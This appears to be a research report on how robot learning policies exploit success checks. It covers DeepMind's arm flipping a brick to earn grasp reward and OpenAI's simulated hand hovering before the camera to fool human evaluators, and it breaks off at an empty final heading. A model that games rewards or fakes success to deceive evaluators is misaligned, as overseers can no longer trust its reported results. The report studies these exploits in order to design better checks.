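# Robot policies that exploit final-state and vision-based success checks

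## How a robot is told that it has succeeded

A robot that learns to handle objects needs a success check, which is a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. The check may be a rule over the state of a simulator, a person watching a camera, a classifier trained on images, or a model that takes images and text. Researchers use the results to train robots, sort training data and score finished robots. Every kind of check makes mistakes, and training on the results can teach a robot behaviour that the check wrongly counts as success. The documented cases go back to 2017, when one simulated arm earned reward by flipping a brick and another appeared to grasp an object by holding its gripper in front of the camera.

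### From attempt to reward

In StackCube, a task from the ManiSkill family of simulated benchmarks for robot manipulation, a robot arm must pick up a red cube, place it on a green cube and let go without the red cube falling. Each attempt is called an episode. The simulator sets the two cubes down at random positions and angles, and the arm then has at most 50 steps to stack them. A policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action, and a rollout is the recorded run of a policy through one episode.

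A policy can learn the task by imitation. *ManiSkill2* (2023), an earlier version of the benchmark, included 1,000 successful trajectories for stacking the cubes. An imitation algorithm adjusts the policy until its actions resemble the recorded ones, without checking whether the policy's own attempts succeed.

Reinforcement learning works from the policy's own attempts. After each step the robot receives a number, the reward $r_t$, and the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total. *RoboReward* (2026), a work on learned rewards for robots, writes that total as

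$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. In practice the algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, compares the rewards, changes the policy's parameters so that actions from the better-paid episodes become more likely, and starts again. One of the experiments discussed below ran 40 such rounds of 126 episodes, about 5,000 attempts in all. Throughout this loop the reward carries everything the algorithm learns about what counts as good. If the designer meant something that the reward leaves out, the algorithm has no access to it.

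The simplest reward is the verdict itself, 1 for a successful episode and 0 for any other. With the cubes, an arm that moves at random will almost never build a stack, so it receives only zeros and the algorithm can't tell better attempts from worse ones. Designers therefore often add a shaping reward for partial progress, such as reaching the red cube or lifting it. In simulated tests, *RoboReward* found that rewards for progress led to faster learning than a success signal alone. However, they also require the designer to choose more reward values, which creates more chances for error.

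### Who or what gives the verdict

Simulators usually check success with a success predicate, a hand-written true-or-false rule. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* gives three conditions for the cube task: the red cube is on top of the green one, to within half a cube's size; the red cube is static; and the robot has let go of it. Checking the rule takes almost no compute, because the simulator already holds the position, orientation and velocity of every object. Hand-written criteria can also be used on physical robots, but someone has to set up the measurement for each task, and the measurement has errors. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on the scores of a video-language model, evaluates its real-world runs with criteria such as a drawer being closed within a tolerance. It is therefore slightly too strong to regard such predicates as confined to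 simulation, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) do in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. Their reason is that a physics engine reports an object's pose exactly, while perception only estimates it.

A person can judge success at nearly any task and usually understands the purpose of the instruction. In the real-robot experiment of *ARS* (2026), a robot had to fasten three screws on the back of a washing machine. The system tracked rotation time and torque and automatically marked timed-out trials as failures, but a trial counted as a success only when a human evaluator confirmed that all three screws were in. Each policy went through 200 such trials, which suggests why people look for less laborious ways to judge success. Human judges also disagree. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that act in the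 physical world, cites a test in which three users reviewed 30 computer-generated simulation tasks and passed 80%, 63% and 41% of them. A person's view also depends on where they are, since someone watching through a camera can't lean over the table to look behind objects.

A trained image classifier replaces the person with a model that has learned, from labelled pictures, what a finished task looks like. *PAKT* (2026) used one on a real robot for each of four assembly tasks, among them inserting a peg and inserting a memory module. The classifier takes the current images from the task-relevant wrist cameras and computes a score between 0 and 1, and the robot receives

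$$r_t = 1 \ \text{ if the score exceeds } 0.85, \qquad r_t = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

*PAKT* trains a separate classifier for each task because success looks so different across tasks. For the cubes, such a classifier would learn to recognize a red square above a green one from a particular angle. It would not directly measure height, contact or weight.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input, so the same model can score the cube, drawer and washing machine tasks when given the instruction for each. Some researchers ask a general-purpose VLM whether the task is done. Others train a dedicated visual reward model, such as Robometer, which scores a rollout from images and an instruction, and use the score as reward. In the *CriticHack* experiments (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Robometer received eight frames from each rollout and returned the probability of success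 at the last one. Those frames are only a sample of what the camera recorded, and the model still has to use the pixels to tell which cube is which.

Wan and colleagues describe the choice of success check as a trade-off between availability, meaning how easily, early and often a verdict can be obtained, and credibility, meaning how well a high score indicates success at the task. Simulator predicates are easy to compute and exactly check the conditions someone wrote down. Those conditions may differ from the task, so predicates don't necessarily avoid the trade-off.

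### What one instant leaves out

Many of these checks use the state of the world at a single moment. If the world passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ during an episode, a snapshot check is a function $c$ of one state, and $c(s_T)$ is the result for the whole episode. Any two episodes that end in the same state get the same result, regardless of how they reached that state or what would have happened next.

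Benchmarks often apply the function more generously than that. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, an audit of three simulated benchmarks, describe the common protocol: the benchmark evaluates the check as the episode runs, stops at the first state the check accepts, and records a success. The verdict is then

$$\max_{t \le T} c(s_t),$$

so that one accepted state anywhere in the episode is enough. *SOLE-R1* has the same rule in its evaluations and is open about the consequence, which is that briefly lifting an object counts as having lifted it. The rule gives a policy many chances to pass, but each reading still covers one state and nothing around it.

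Such a reading does not show whether the result lasts. The "static" condition in the cube task helps, since velocity is part of the simulator's state, but a cube that has just begun to tip can still pass because it is moving very slowly. The direct remedy is to keep checking over a period of time. *ManiSkill* (2021), the first version of the benchmark, required an opened cabinet door to stay still for a period before the attempt counted. In *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026), a real robot stacks a Rubik's cube on a block, and the stack must remain stable throughout an observation period after release. When Song and colleagues repaired faulty checks, they required the success conditions to hold for one second.

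A check on the final state also ignores how the robot reached it. Designers often want this. The first *ManiSkill* deliberately let the robot open a door by the handle or by the edge, so that a policy could find its own way. This is a fault when the instruction specifies how to do something. A photograph of a bottle, for example, cannot show whether the robot shook it. Song and colleagues found a check for a bottle-shaking task that counted the task as done once the robot had lifted the bottle 3 cm, even if it never shook it.

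A success rule covers only the objects it names. A rule about a red cube and a green cube does not cover a cup that the arm knocked over on the way. A designer could add the cup to the rule, but would also have to store the cup's starting position, which the last state does not contain. Wan and colleagues report that some rollouts pass the success predicate but break a stated safety property. In the benchmarks that measure task completion and safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

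A check that works from images is also limited by what the camera can record. A gripper can hide the gap between two cubes, and an image does not show whether the fingers are still pressing. How much this matters depends on the task, as an experiment in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) illustrates. Bedi simulated a two-armed robot handing over a cube and inserting a peg, and disturbed the objects so that some attempts failed. A crude check based on the robot's joint readings flagged successes, and Bedi kept 500 flagged episodes per task. Of these, 238 were actually failures in the handover task and 159 in the insertion task. A detector using joint velocities caught 97% of the false successes in the handover but only 65% in the insertion, while a detector using the final camera image caught 99% and 94%.

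A single picture can be very good evidence of whether a robot succeeded when failure leaves an object visibly in the wrong place. The joint-velocity figures are probably too high for real robots because, as Bedi notes, they rest on differences of about one part in a thousand in a simulator without sensor noise. The image figures also come from simulation, with a clean view and scripted motions that no algorithm had tuned to look successful.

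### When an error becomes exploitation

A false positive is a failed attempt that the check accepts as a success. Song and colleagues call false positives in simulated benchmarks "phantom successes". In these, the robot does part of the task, does something else, or only passes through an accepted state. Checks also reject successful attempts, which wastes them, but a policy can exploit only the false positives.

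The effect of a false positive depends on how the verdict is used. If a laboratory is ranking finished policies, a false positive inflates a score and may put the wrong policy on top. If the laboratory is filtering data, a false positive adds a failed attempt to the collection as a positive example, and a policy that later imitates the collection learns from the failure. In both uses the attempts were produced without reference to the check, so its errors appear about as often as the policies happen to trigger them. In training, by contrast, the algorithm changes the policy in whatever direction raises the verdicts, and a kind of failure that the check reliably accepts is rewarded as much as a real success. Wan and colleagues conclude that an average error rate may be enough to judge a check used for ranking or filtering, but that one rare region of wrong scores can make a training reward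 unusable. They say the same of checks that decide, while the robot is running, which actions it may take. Filtering becomes more like training when a laboratory repeats it, with each policy producing the attempts from which the check selects data for the next.

In this report, exploitation means a rise in false positives caused by training or searching against the success check. A policy trained only by imitation can produce false positives without exploiting the check. Suppose a policy that learned the cube task from demonstrations sometimes releases the red cube too near the edge, and the check records a success just before the cube slides off. The check played no part in training, so a stricter one would have left the policy unchanged. Showing exploitation requires the false-positive rates before and after training, and evidence that the check was responsible for the rise.

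Luo and colleagues provide all three in an experiment on opening a drawer. Their starting policy opened the wrong drawer and failed the task in 14.1% of attempts, and Robometer scored those failures almost as high as successes. No learned reward had shaped this policy, so at this stage the high scores were only errors. Training against Robometer then raised the share of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 percentage points. The same training using the simulator's record of whether the task was complete changed the share by 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error. The difference between the two runs can be attributed to Robometer.

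Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the underlying idea a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of the proxy, the reward actually in use. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

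In the cube task, let the true reward be 1 if the stack is still standing ten seconds after release, and the proxy 1 if a snapshot check accepts at least one state during the episode. Suppose a careful policy $\pi'$ passes the check in 70% of episodes, with every one of those stacks standing, while a hasty policy $\pi$ passes in 90% but leaves only 40% standing. The hasty policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The definition requires only that such a pair exist, and Skalse and colleagues proved that one always does over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), unless one of the two rewards is constant. In practice, then, every imperfect success check is hackable, and the open question about any given check is whether training will arrive at the bad policy.

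*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined reward hacking differently, as optimizing a proxy in a way that leaves a policy with less true reward than a base policy had. If task success is the true reward, the drawer policy would not meet this definition, because its success rate rose by 10.2 points during the same training that taught it to open the wrong drawer more often. Exploitation can therefore increase even as the success rate rises, so detecting it requires counting false positives before and after training, using a different judge from the one that gave the reward.

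## How a stacking robot earned reward by flipping the brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. While they were designing the reward, an arm learned to turn the first brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasping rule counted an overturned brick as lifted. They also saw grasps that were useless for stacking, and an arm that held the brick without ever stacking it.

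### The task and its reward

The group, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, modelled the simulated arm on the Jaco, a commercial arm with six joints and three fingers. Each episode lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, and began with both bricks on the table and the arm in a random pose. At every step the policy received the joint angles and velocities and the position and orientation of both bricks, and set the speed of all nine joints.

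The robot learned with a variant of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). In DDPG, one neural network learns to estimate the total reward that will follow an action, and a second, the policy, shifts towards actions with higher estimates. The estimates come only from what the arm has tried so far, which matters for all three failures.

Popov and colleagues first gave a reward of 1 at every step on which the bricks were stacked and 0 at every other step. On the full task the arm learned nothing from this, so they added shaping rewards for the earlier stages. The reward at each step became

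$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if brick 1 is stacked on brick 2,} \\ 0.25 & \text{if not, but brick 1 is at least 3 cm above the table,} \\ 0.125 & \text{if neither, but the fingertips are close to brick 1,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The arm receives this amount at every step while the condition holds. If it reaches the brick after 20 steps, lifts it after 40 and stacks it after 60, it collects 2.5 for reaching, 5 for holding and 90 for the finished stack.

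Even with this reward, the arm got no further than grasping when every episode began with both bricks on the table. It learned to complete the stack only when Popov and colleagues added two smoothly varying terms. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the hand approached the first brick, and the other raised the reward for holding that brick from 0.25 towards 0.5 as the brick approached the second.

### The overturned brick

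The grasping rule depends only on the brick's height, not on the fingers or contact. Popov and colleagues reasoned that a brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. But in one version of the reward, they calculated the height from the wrong reference point on the brick, and an arm learned to earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post about behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without the intended outcome, identify the reference point as the brick's bottom face. A little geometry shows why that choice matters. Let $z_c$ be the height of the brick's centre above the table, $d$ the distance from the centre to the bottom face, and $\varphi$ the angle by which the arm has tipped the brick. The middle of the bottom face is then at height

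$$z = z_c - d\cos\varphi.$$

When the brick stands upright on the table, $z_c = d$ and $\varphi = 0$, so the height of its bottom face is zero. The arm can raise that face by lifting the brick or by tipping it over. Once the brick is upside down, $\cos\varphi = -1$ and the "bottom" face is on top, at roughly the brick's full height. Popov and colleagues don't give the brick's dimensions, but the overturned brick must have cleared the threshold, because the arm got its reward. If they had measured the height at the brick's centre, the second term would have vanished and flipping the brick would have gained the arm almost nothing.

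The post describes the reward as based on the height of the brick's bottom face, which suggests that more height earned more reward. One reader pointed out that the arm should then have preferred to put the brick upside down on top of the other one. One of the post's authors replied that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, and that an upside-down stack would have been a harder way to earn the same shaping reward. The formulas in the 2017 paper match the reply. A fixed amount also explains why the arm stopped where it did, since lifting the overturned brick higher would have added nothing to the grasping reward.

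Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the task specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, but this seems only partly right for the flip. If the faulty version gave a reward of 1 per step for a stack, as the published one does, flipping was never the best policy. An arm that flips the brick after 30 steps collects 30 over the rest of the episode, while one that stacks after 60 steps collects 90 from the stack alone. The mistaken reference point caused the flip to earn reward, but the arm kept doing it because it had not found anything better. A better search would probably have led away from the exploit here, although Krakovna and colleagues warn that better algorithms may find intricate exploits that poorer ones miss, which may well be true in general.

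*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where the environment has a glitch or a missing constraint. It describes the boundary as fuzzy, but the brick flip falls fairly clearly in the first group. Nothing in the accounts of the case points to a physics error, and a real arm given the same reward could earn it by flipping a real brick. The fix was to measure from a different point.

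The flip exploited a shaping reward, which the simulator computed at every step, and not the final test for a stack. Under that test, an episode that ended with an overturned brick on the table was a failure. The case therefore shows that training can find an error in a simple geometric rule, even one backed by a sensible argument, but it isn't an example of a failed stack passing as a success. The evidence is also slight. Popov and colleagues describe the flip in part of one sentence and show it in a video. They don't report how many arms learned it or how often an untrained arm turned the brick over by accident. Exploitation is defined by a rise in false positives, and the evidence for that rise is their explanation, not a count.

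### Bad grasps and endless holding

Unsuitable grasps can arise without a programming error. The reaching rule checks whether the point between the fingertips is inside a box around the brick, and the grasping rule checks height. An arm that pinches the brick at an awkward angle, or with its fingers where the second brick has to go, receives the same 0.25 per step as an arm with a clean grip. Only the later reward for stacking could distinguish the two grasps, and an arm that has never stacked anything has never received it. By the time the arm tries to stack, it may have to unlearn a well-practised grasp.

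In the third failure that Popov and colleagues report, an arm did not stack the bricks because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. They don't describe the movement in between, but it presumably involves lowering and releasing the brick.

A simplified example, without discounting, gives an idea of the sums involved. Suppose that the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left. If it keeps holding, it receives $0.25 \times 100 = 25$. If it lets go, it receives nothing for 10 steps and then, with probability $p$, the full reward of 1 on each of the remaining 90. Letting go is better only if

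$$90p > 25, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.28 \text{ approximately.}$$

An arm that has hardly ever completed a stack has a $p$ close to zero, so holding the brick is its better option. But holding gives it no practice at stacking, so $p$ stays where it is. The success rate needed to make stacking worthwhile also rises as time runs out. With 20 steps left it is above 50%, and with 13 or fewer even a certain stack earns less than holding on. The example somewhat understates the value of trying to stack, because an arm that drops the brick might have time to pick it up again.

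The interruption matters less than the paper's explanation suggests. Even without the 10 unrewarded steps, $p$ would have to exceed 0.25, because holding earns a quarter of the full reward at every step. The reward function that finally worked gave even more for holding, close to 0.5 per step for a brick right beside its target, which would raise the threshold in the same example to about 0.56. It probably worked because it also encouraged the arm to bring the brick to a place where stacking was easy, which raised $p$ too. The published test for a stack also doesn't require the arm to let go, so the arm could carry the brick into position and start to collect the full reward with its fingers still closed.

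That omission caused a different problem on a real robot nine years later. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, trained a policy in simulation to build towers of cubes, and ended each episode as a success once every cube was in place, even if the last one was still in the gripper. On a physical arm, all five cubes reached their goals in 8 of 10 runs, but in only 5 did the policy also release the last cube and leave both towers standing. In the other three, it kept holding the cube near its goal. Two of the five releases were late, at 29 seconds and about two minutes. Unlike the DeepMind arm, which held on because it was rewarded for holding, this policy got no reward for doing so. It never learned to release the last cube because simulated episodes ended before release could make any difference. Mattes and colleagues expect that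 requiring release during training would remove the problem.

### Paying for progress without paying for delay

A method for avoiding the incentive to hold was already 18 years old in 2017. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add reward for progress without changing which policy is best, provided the added reward is a difference in "potential" between one state and the next. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that rates how promising each state is, and the arm receives an additional

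$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

when it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of addition gives this guarantee, apart from rescaling the original reward. If episodes have a fixed length, the potential must also be zero in the last state, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out.

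In the holding example, let $\Phi$ be 0.25 while the arm holds the brick and 0 otherwise, again without discounting. The arm receives 0.25 once, when it picks the brick up, and loses 0.25 when it lets go or the episode ends. Holding the brick for another 100 steps earns nothing, so trying to stack is worthwhile for any $p$ above zero. The theorem's guarantee about the best policy holds even if $\Phi$ is wrong. If the height were measured at the bottom face, a flip would earn 0.25, but the arm would lose it when the episode ended. However, the DeepMind arm hadn't found the best policy, so a mistaken potential could still lead it to practise flipping for a long time.

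A simpler alternative is to reward each stage only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish, and that a one-time bonus avoids this accumulation but can still change which behaviour scores best. With a single reward of 0.25, the arm would have earned nothing more by continuing to hold the brick, but it could still have earned that reward by flipping it.

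The same incentive still arises with newer methods. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, warn that robots trained on a learned progress score can come to prefer high-scoring intermediate states to finishing the task, and they use potential-based shaping to prevent this. *FlowDPG* (2026) tested the effect of removing parts of the reward in a task where a robot opens a case, handles what is inside, closes the case and puts it down. Without the bonus for completing a stage, the learning signal only weakly favoured finishing a stage over hovering near its end, and coverage of the task's stages ended at 76%. Without any reward for progress or completed stages, coverage fell to 60%, below that of the policy from which training had started. Removing these shaping rewards can thus open up a different shortcut. A closed case looks much the same before and after the work inside it,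 and the robot often skipped that work and put the case straight down.

### Starting closer to the goal

Popov and colleagues eliminated the need for shaping rewards by changing where episodes began. In one version, some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper. This improved learning with every shaped reward, but the arm still learned nothing with the plain reward for stacking. In the other version, a previously trained controller carried out part of the task and the learning arm took over at a random point. Some episodes then began so close to a finished stack that the arm could complete it by chance, and the plain reward was enough. All the arms in this condition learned to stack within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. Because the arm received no reward for grasping, it gained nothing by flipping or holding the brick. The method requires a human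 demonstrator or an earlier policy that can already do at least part of the task.

The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The paper doesn't specify which combination of reward and starting states produced that figure, but the failures met during design didn't prevent a working policy. The test for a stack was fairly lenient. It required only that the centre of the first brick lie inside a small box above the second, and didn't check whether the brick was the right way up, whether the arm had let go, or whether the stack would stay up. Popov and colleagues report no policy that took advantage of this. Their reward gave some protection because the policy received it for each step on which the bricks were stacked. A stack that lasted an instant therefore received very little reward, whereas a benchmark that stops at the first accepted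 state would have counted it as a full success.

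## How a simulated robot faked a grasp in front of the camera

Human judges can catch failures that badly written rules miss, such as an overturned brick, but they can also introduce errors of their own. OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about joint work with DeepMind, describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects while people judged its behaviour on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

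### From a viewer's choice to the robot's reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the post, describe a loop of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximize a predicted reward. The prediction comes from a second neural network, the reward model.
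2. A program cuts pairs of short excerpts from the rollouts and shows them to a person as video clips, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them.
3. A training process fits the reward model to all the choices so far, and the policy carries on with the updated rewards.

Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the total predicted reward over a clip $\sigma$. The reward model's prediction that a person will prefer clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

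$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}.$$

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, so a mistaken choice has the same influence as a correct one.

Suppose viewers compare a hand hovering in front of the object with a hand plainly off to one side, and prefer the hovering hand 90% of the time. The formula matches their choices if the hovering clip's total reward is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ higher. If they then compare hovering with a real grasp, can't see any difference, and pick each half the time, the formula matches their choices only if the two totals are equal. Hovering then earns as much reward as grasping, and it is probably much easier to learn because the hand doesn't have to touch anything.

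Christiano and colleagues' method assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This is a reasonable allowance for inattention, but an error caused by the viewpoint pushes most viewers in the same direction. In the example, the assumption makes the problem slightly worse, because the method treats some of the dissenting choices as noise and the gap in reward grows from 2.2 to 2.8. The method also trains several reward models and has people judge the clips on which the models' predictions differ most. If all the models have learned from the same mistaken choices, their predictions about hovering will tend to be similar, and people will be less likely to see those clips again.

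More feedback does correct a different kind of error. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post about the same work, describes a policy trained to play the video game Pong. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model had to estimate the value of situations that nobody had judged, and the policy learned to hit the ball back and forth without ever winning or losing a point. A person who keeps giving feedback can notice such behaviour and mark it down. In the grasping case, people watching through the same camera would have kept confirming the mistake. People in the paper's experiments judged less than 1% of what the policies did, so each misjudgement also affected the reward for many attempts that nobody watched.

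Nothing in the training loop requires a policy to represent an evaluator, or even a camera, although the OpenAI post describes such policies as tricking the evaluators. The hand presumably drifted in front of the object in some early clips, viewers preferred those clips, and the algorithm made the movements in them more likely. The same process would have led towards a real grasp if the viewers had been able to recognize one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models this situation mathematically, with a person who sees only part of what happens and chooses according to what they believe happened. It proves that, under certain conditions, training on such choices is guaranteed to produce policies that inflate their apparent performance, take extra steps to make an impression, or both.

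### What OpenAI published

The faked grasp appears only in OpenAI's post, although accounts of it often cite the paper. The paper's eight simulated robot tasks include walking, balancing a pendulum and reaching for a point, but none involves grasping. DeepMind's post doesn't mention the case either. OpenAI describes it in two sentences and a short animation, and doesn't report a success rate, the number of runs or comparisons, or any measurement of the scene.

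As with the flipped brick, nobody has published a count of false positives before and after training. It is fairly safe to infer that training caused them, because the policy began with random movements, which would seldom hold a hand steadily in front of an object. A count would have been easy to make, since the simulator had the true positions of the hand and the object.

Later retellings add little. *AI Finds A Way* cites OpenAI's post and attributes the failure to the single camera perspective. At one point it also describes the person as judging in real time, whereas the published method used recorded clips. Either way, the viewers saw movement and not just a final frame. Christiano and colleagues had found that the reward model learned considerably more from a comparison of clips than from a comparison of single frames. The grasping failure came from the viewpoint, because every frame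 lacked the same information about depth.

When a viewer can't judge depth, movement can sometimes show whether a grasp is real. If the hand rises and the object stays on the table, any viewer can see that the grasp was false. OpenAI doesn't say whether the task included lifting, but a hovering hand is convincing only while the object isn't supposed to move.

### What one camera loses

In a simple camera model, an object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ has a width in the image of

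$$w = \frac{fW}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the focal length, here in pixels. The image records only the ratio of width to distance. A 6 cm cube at 1.0 m looks exactly as wide as a 4.8 cm object at 0.8 m.

OpenAI didn't publish the actual values, so this example assumes $f = 500$ pixels and a gripper whose fingers are 8 cm apart. The cube, 1.0 m from the camera, appears 30 pixels wide. If the gripper is held at 0.8 m, directly between the camera and the cube, its opening appears 50 pixels wide. The cube then seems to sit between the fingers with 10 pixels to spare on each side, although the fingers are 20 cm short of it. The illusion works anywhere along the line from the camera to the cube, and the space around the cube looks larger as the gripper gets closer to the camera.

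At the cube's true distance, the gripper's opening would be only 40 pixels wide, so a viewer who knew how large it should look could work out that the gripper was too close to the camera. But the gripper opens and closes, and an 8 cm opening at 0.8 m looks as wide as a 10 cm opening at 1.0 m. The thickness of the fingers is a better guide, if the viewer has something to compare it with.

Occlusion, in which one object hides another, shows which object is nearer to the camera but not how far apart they are. If the hand covers part of the cube, the hand is nearer, but this is often true in a real grasp too. The hand may also hide the places where its fingers would touch the cube, so a viewer has to guess whether they do.

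### The white lines

OpenAI responded by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to estimate depth. In its post, OpenAI reported that this addressed the problem but gave no figures from before and after the change.

Better visual cues could work without any other change to the training loop, because viewers who can recognize a hovering hand will stop preferring it. The reward model in the paper computes reward from the policy's observations and actions, not from the video shown to the person. If the observations in the grasping task included the positions of the hand and the object, the reward model could already have distinguished a real grasp from a false one, and only the people's choices were wrong. The older choices would still have some influence unless OpenAI discarded them, and OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether it did.

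The lines helped people judge that scene, but only from one view. A different scene would need its own cues, and a hand can cover a line as easily as a cube. In the example above, a gripper 1 cm short of the cube's distance isn't holding anything, yet its opening appears 40.4 pixels wide instead of 40. Lines that reveal a gap of 20 cm may therefore help little with the last centimetre.

Lang and colleagues also studied whether a reward model could account for what viewers can't see. They found that if the blind spot is known, the right reward can sometimes be recovered, up to a constant, but in other realistic cases the ambiguity remains. If real and false grasps always produce identical clips, no number of comparisons between them can show which is which.

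### A second camera

A second camera at the side would remove most of the ambiguity in the example. If it were 1.0 m away, at a right angle to the first camera and with the same focal length, the 20 cm gap between gripper and cube would be 100 pixels wide in its image. In each camera's view, the gripper lines up with the cube when it is on the line between the camera and the cube, extended beyond the cube, and the lines from two separate cameras cross only at the cube. The side camera may also show fingers that the hand hides from the front.

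The benefit of a second camera depends on how the judge combines the views. Suppose each view is scored 0 or 1 and the reward is the average. A hovering hand that passes from the front but fails from the side gets 0.5, while an obvious miss gets 0, so training can still favour hovering until the policy finds a real grasp. Using the lower of the two scores would remove that reward, but it would also reject real grasps whenever something blocked one camera.

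Averaging scores across cameras is still an obvious choice. *RMTL* (2026), a method for training robots on scores from a vision-language model, averages over six fixed cameras because the gripper may hide the cube from any one of them. In an example from the paper, images of the same instant from the six cameras received substantially different scores.

Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, compared averaging with a model that processes two views together. They started from Robometer, the visual reward model in the drawer experiment, and trained it to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulated cube stacking, where a cube behind another can look as if it is on top, they obtained these average errors with cameras at familiar angles:

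| Input to the reward model | Average error in progress |
|---|---|
| One camera | 0.140 |
| Two cameras, scores averaged | 0.145 |
| Two cameras, processed together | 0.046 |

Averaging helped more in two of the other three simulated tasks, but processing the views together reduced the error by a further 41–69% across all four. Averaging in a bad view can also make the result worse. When Tu and colleagues tested the original Robometer on picking up a cube, its correlation score fell from 0.788 with the best camera alone to 0.434 when they averaged in the worst one. On a real robot with one fixed camera and one on the wrist, joint processing lowered the error from 0.103 to 0.081.

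These are good reasons to combine views before scoring them, but the experiments don't measure how well the model resists a faked grasp. The simulated error figures leave out failed attempts that lack progress labels, the real recordings contain no failures, and Tu and colleagues haven't yet trained a policy on the model's scores.

Other recent judges also use several cameras, but there is less evidence about what the extra ones contribute. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) gave a vision-language model ten frames from the main camera and, where available, the final frame from each of the others. The model's balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2% on a familiar type of robot with two extra views and 78.2% on recordings from unfamiliar settings with only the main camera. Because the robots and scenes also differed, this comparison doesn't show whether the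 extra views helped. Chen also warns that success can't be judged when the object or its target is out of sight, which is common with wrist cameras. Even a human labeller marked 65 of 200 videos from the robotics community as unclear.

*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that combines overhead and wrist camera views to decide, for example, whether a pen is in its holder. The evaluation used different examples for single-view and multi-view success detection, so comparing the scores doesn't show how much an additional camera helps.

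### Width and force

A robot can also check a grasp without a camera. Its gripper's fingers stop 6 cm apart if they close on a 6 cm cube but meet if there is nothing between them. A force sensor in the wrist would register about 2 newtons more after the robot lifted a 200-gram cube. The hovering hand would fail both tests regardless of where the camera was.

Touch can reveal a poor grasp earlier than vision. In *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), a real robot hand had to pick a target out of clutter. The version that used vision alone succeeded in 14 of 25 attempts, and often repeated a cycle of grasping badly, failing to lift the target and grasping again. A version with force and touch readings detected weak or unbalanced contact and adjusted its grip before lifting. In that experiment, the policy used the readings to guide its actions, but a success check could use them too.

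Contact alone is still an imperfect test of a grasp. *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026) recorded 10,000 grasps with a robot hand. Some succeeded with contact at only one fingertip or none, because another part of the hand supported the object or the touch was too light to register. A rule that required contact at the thumb and at least one other fingertip only partly predicted whether a grasp succeeded. The analysis also had to exclude cases where the fingers touched each other.

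That last detail matters if the reward includes touch, because a policy could register fingertip contact by pressing its fingers together. It could also pass a width test by stopping its fingers 6 cm apart in empty air. A stricter check would measure the width while the motor is still pushing the fingers closed, then require the object to rise with the hand.

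## Success classifiers trained on images

Outside a simulator, a robot has no ready record of where every object is, and nobody can judge tens of thousands of attempts by hand. Around 2018, researchers began to reward robots with the scores of image classifiers trained on pictures of the finished task. Such a classifier can be accurate on its training pictures but wrong about those a robot produces as it learns.

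### From pictures to reward

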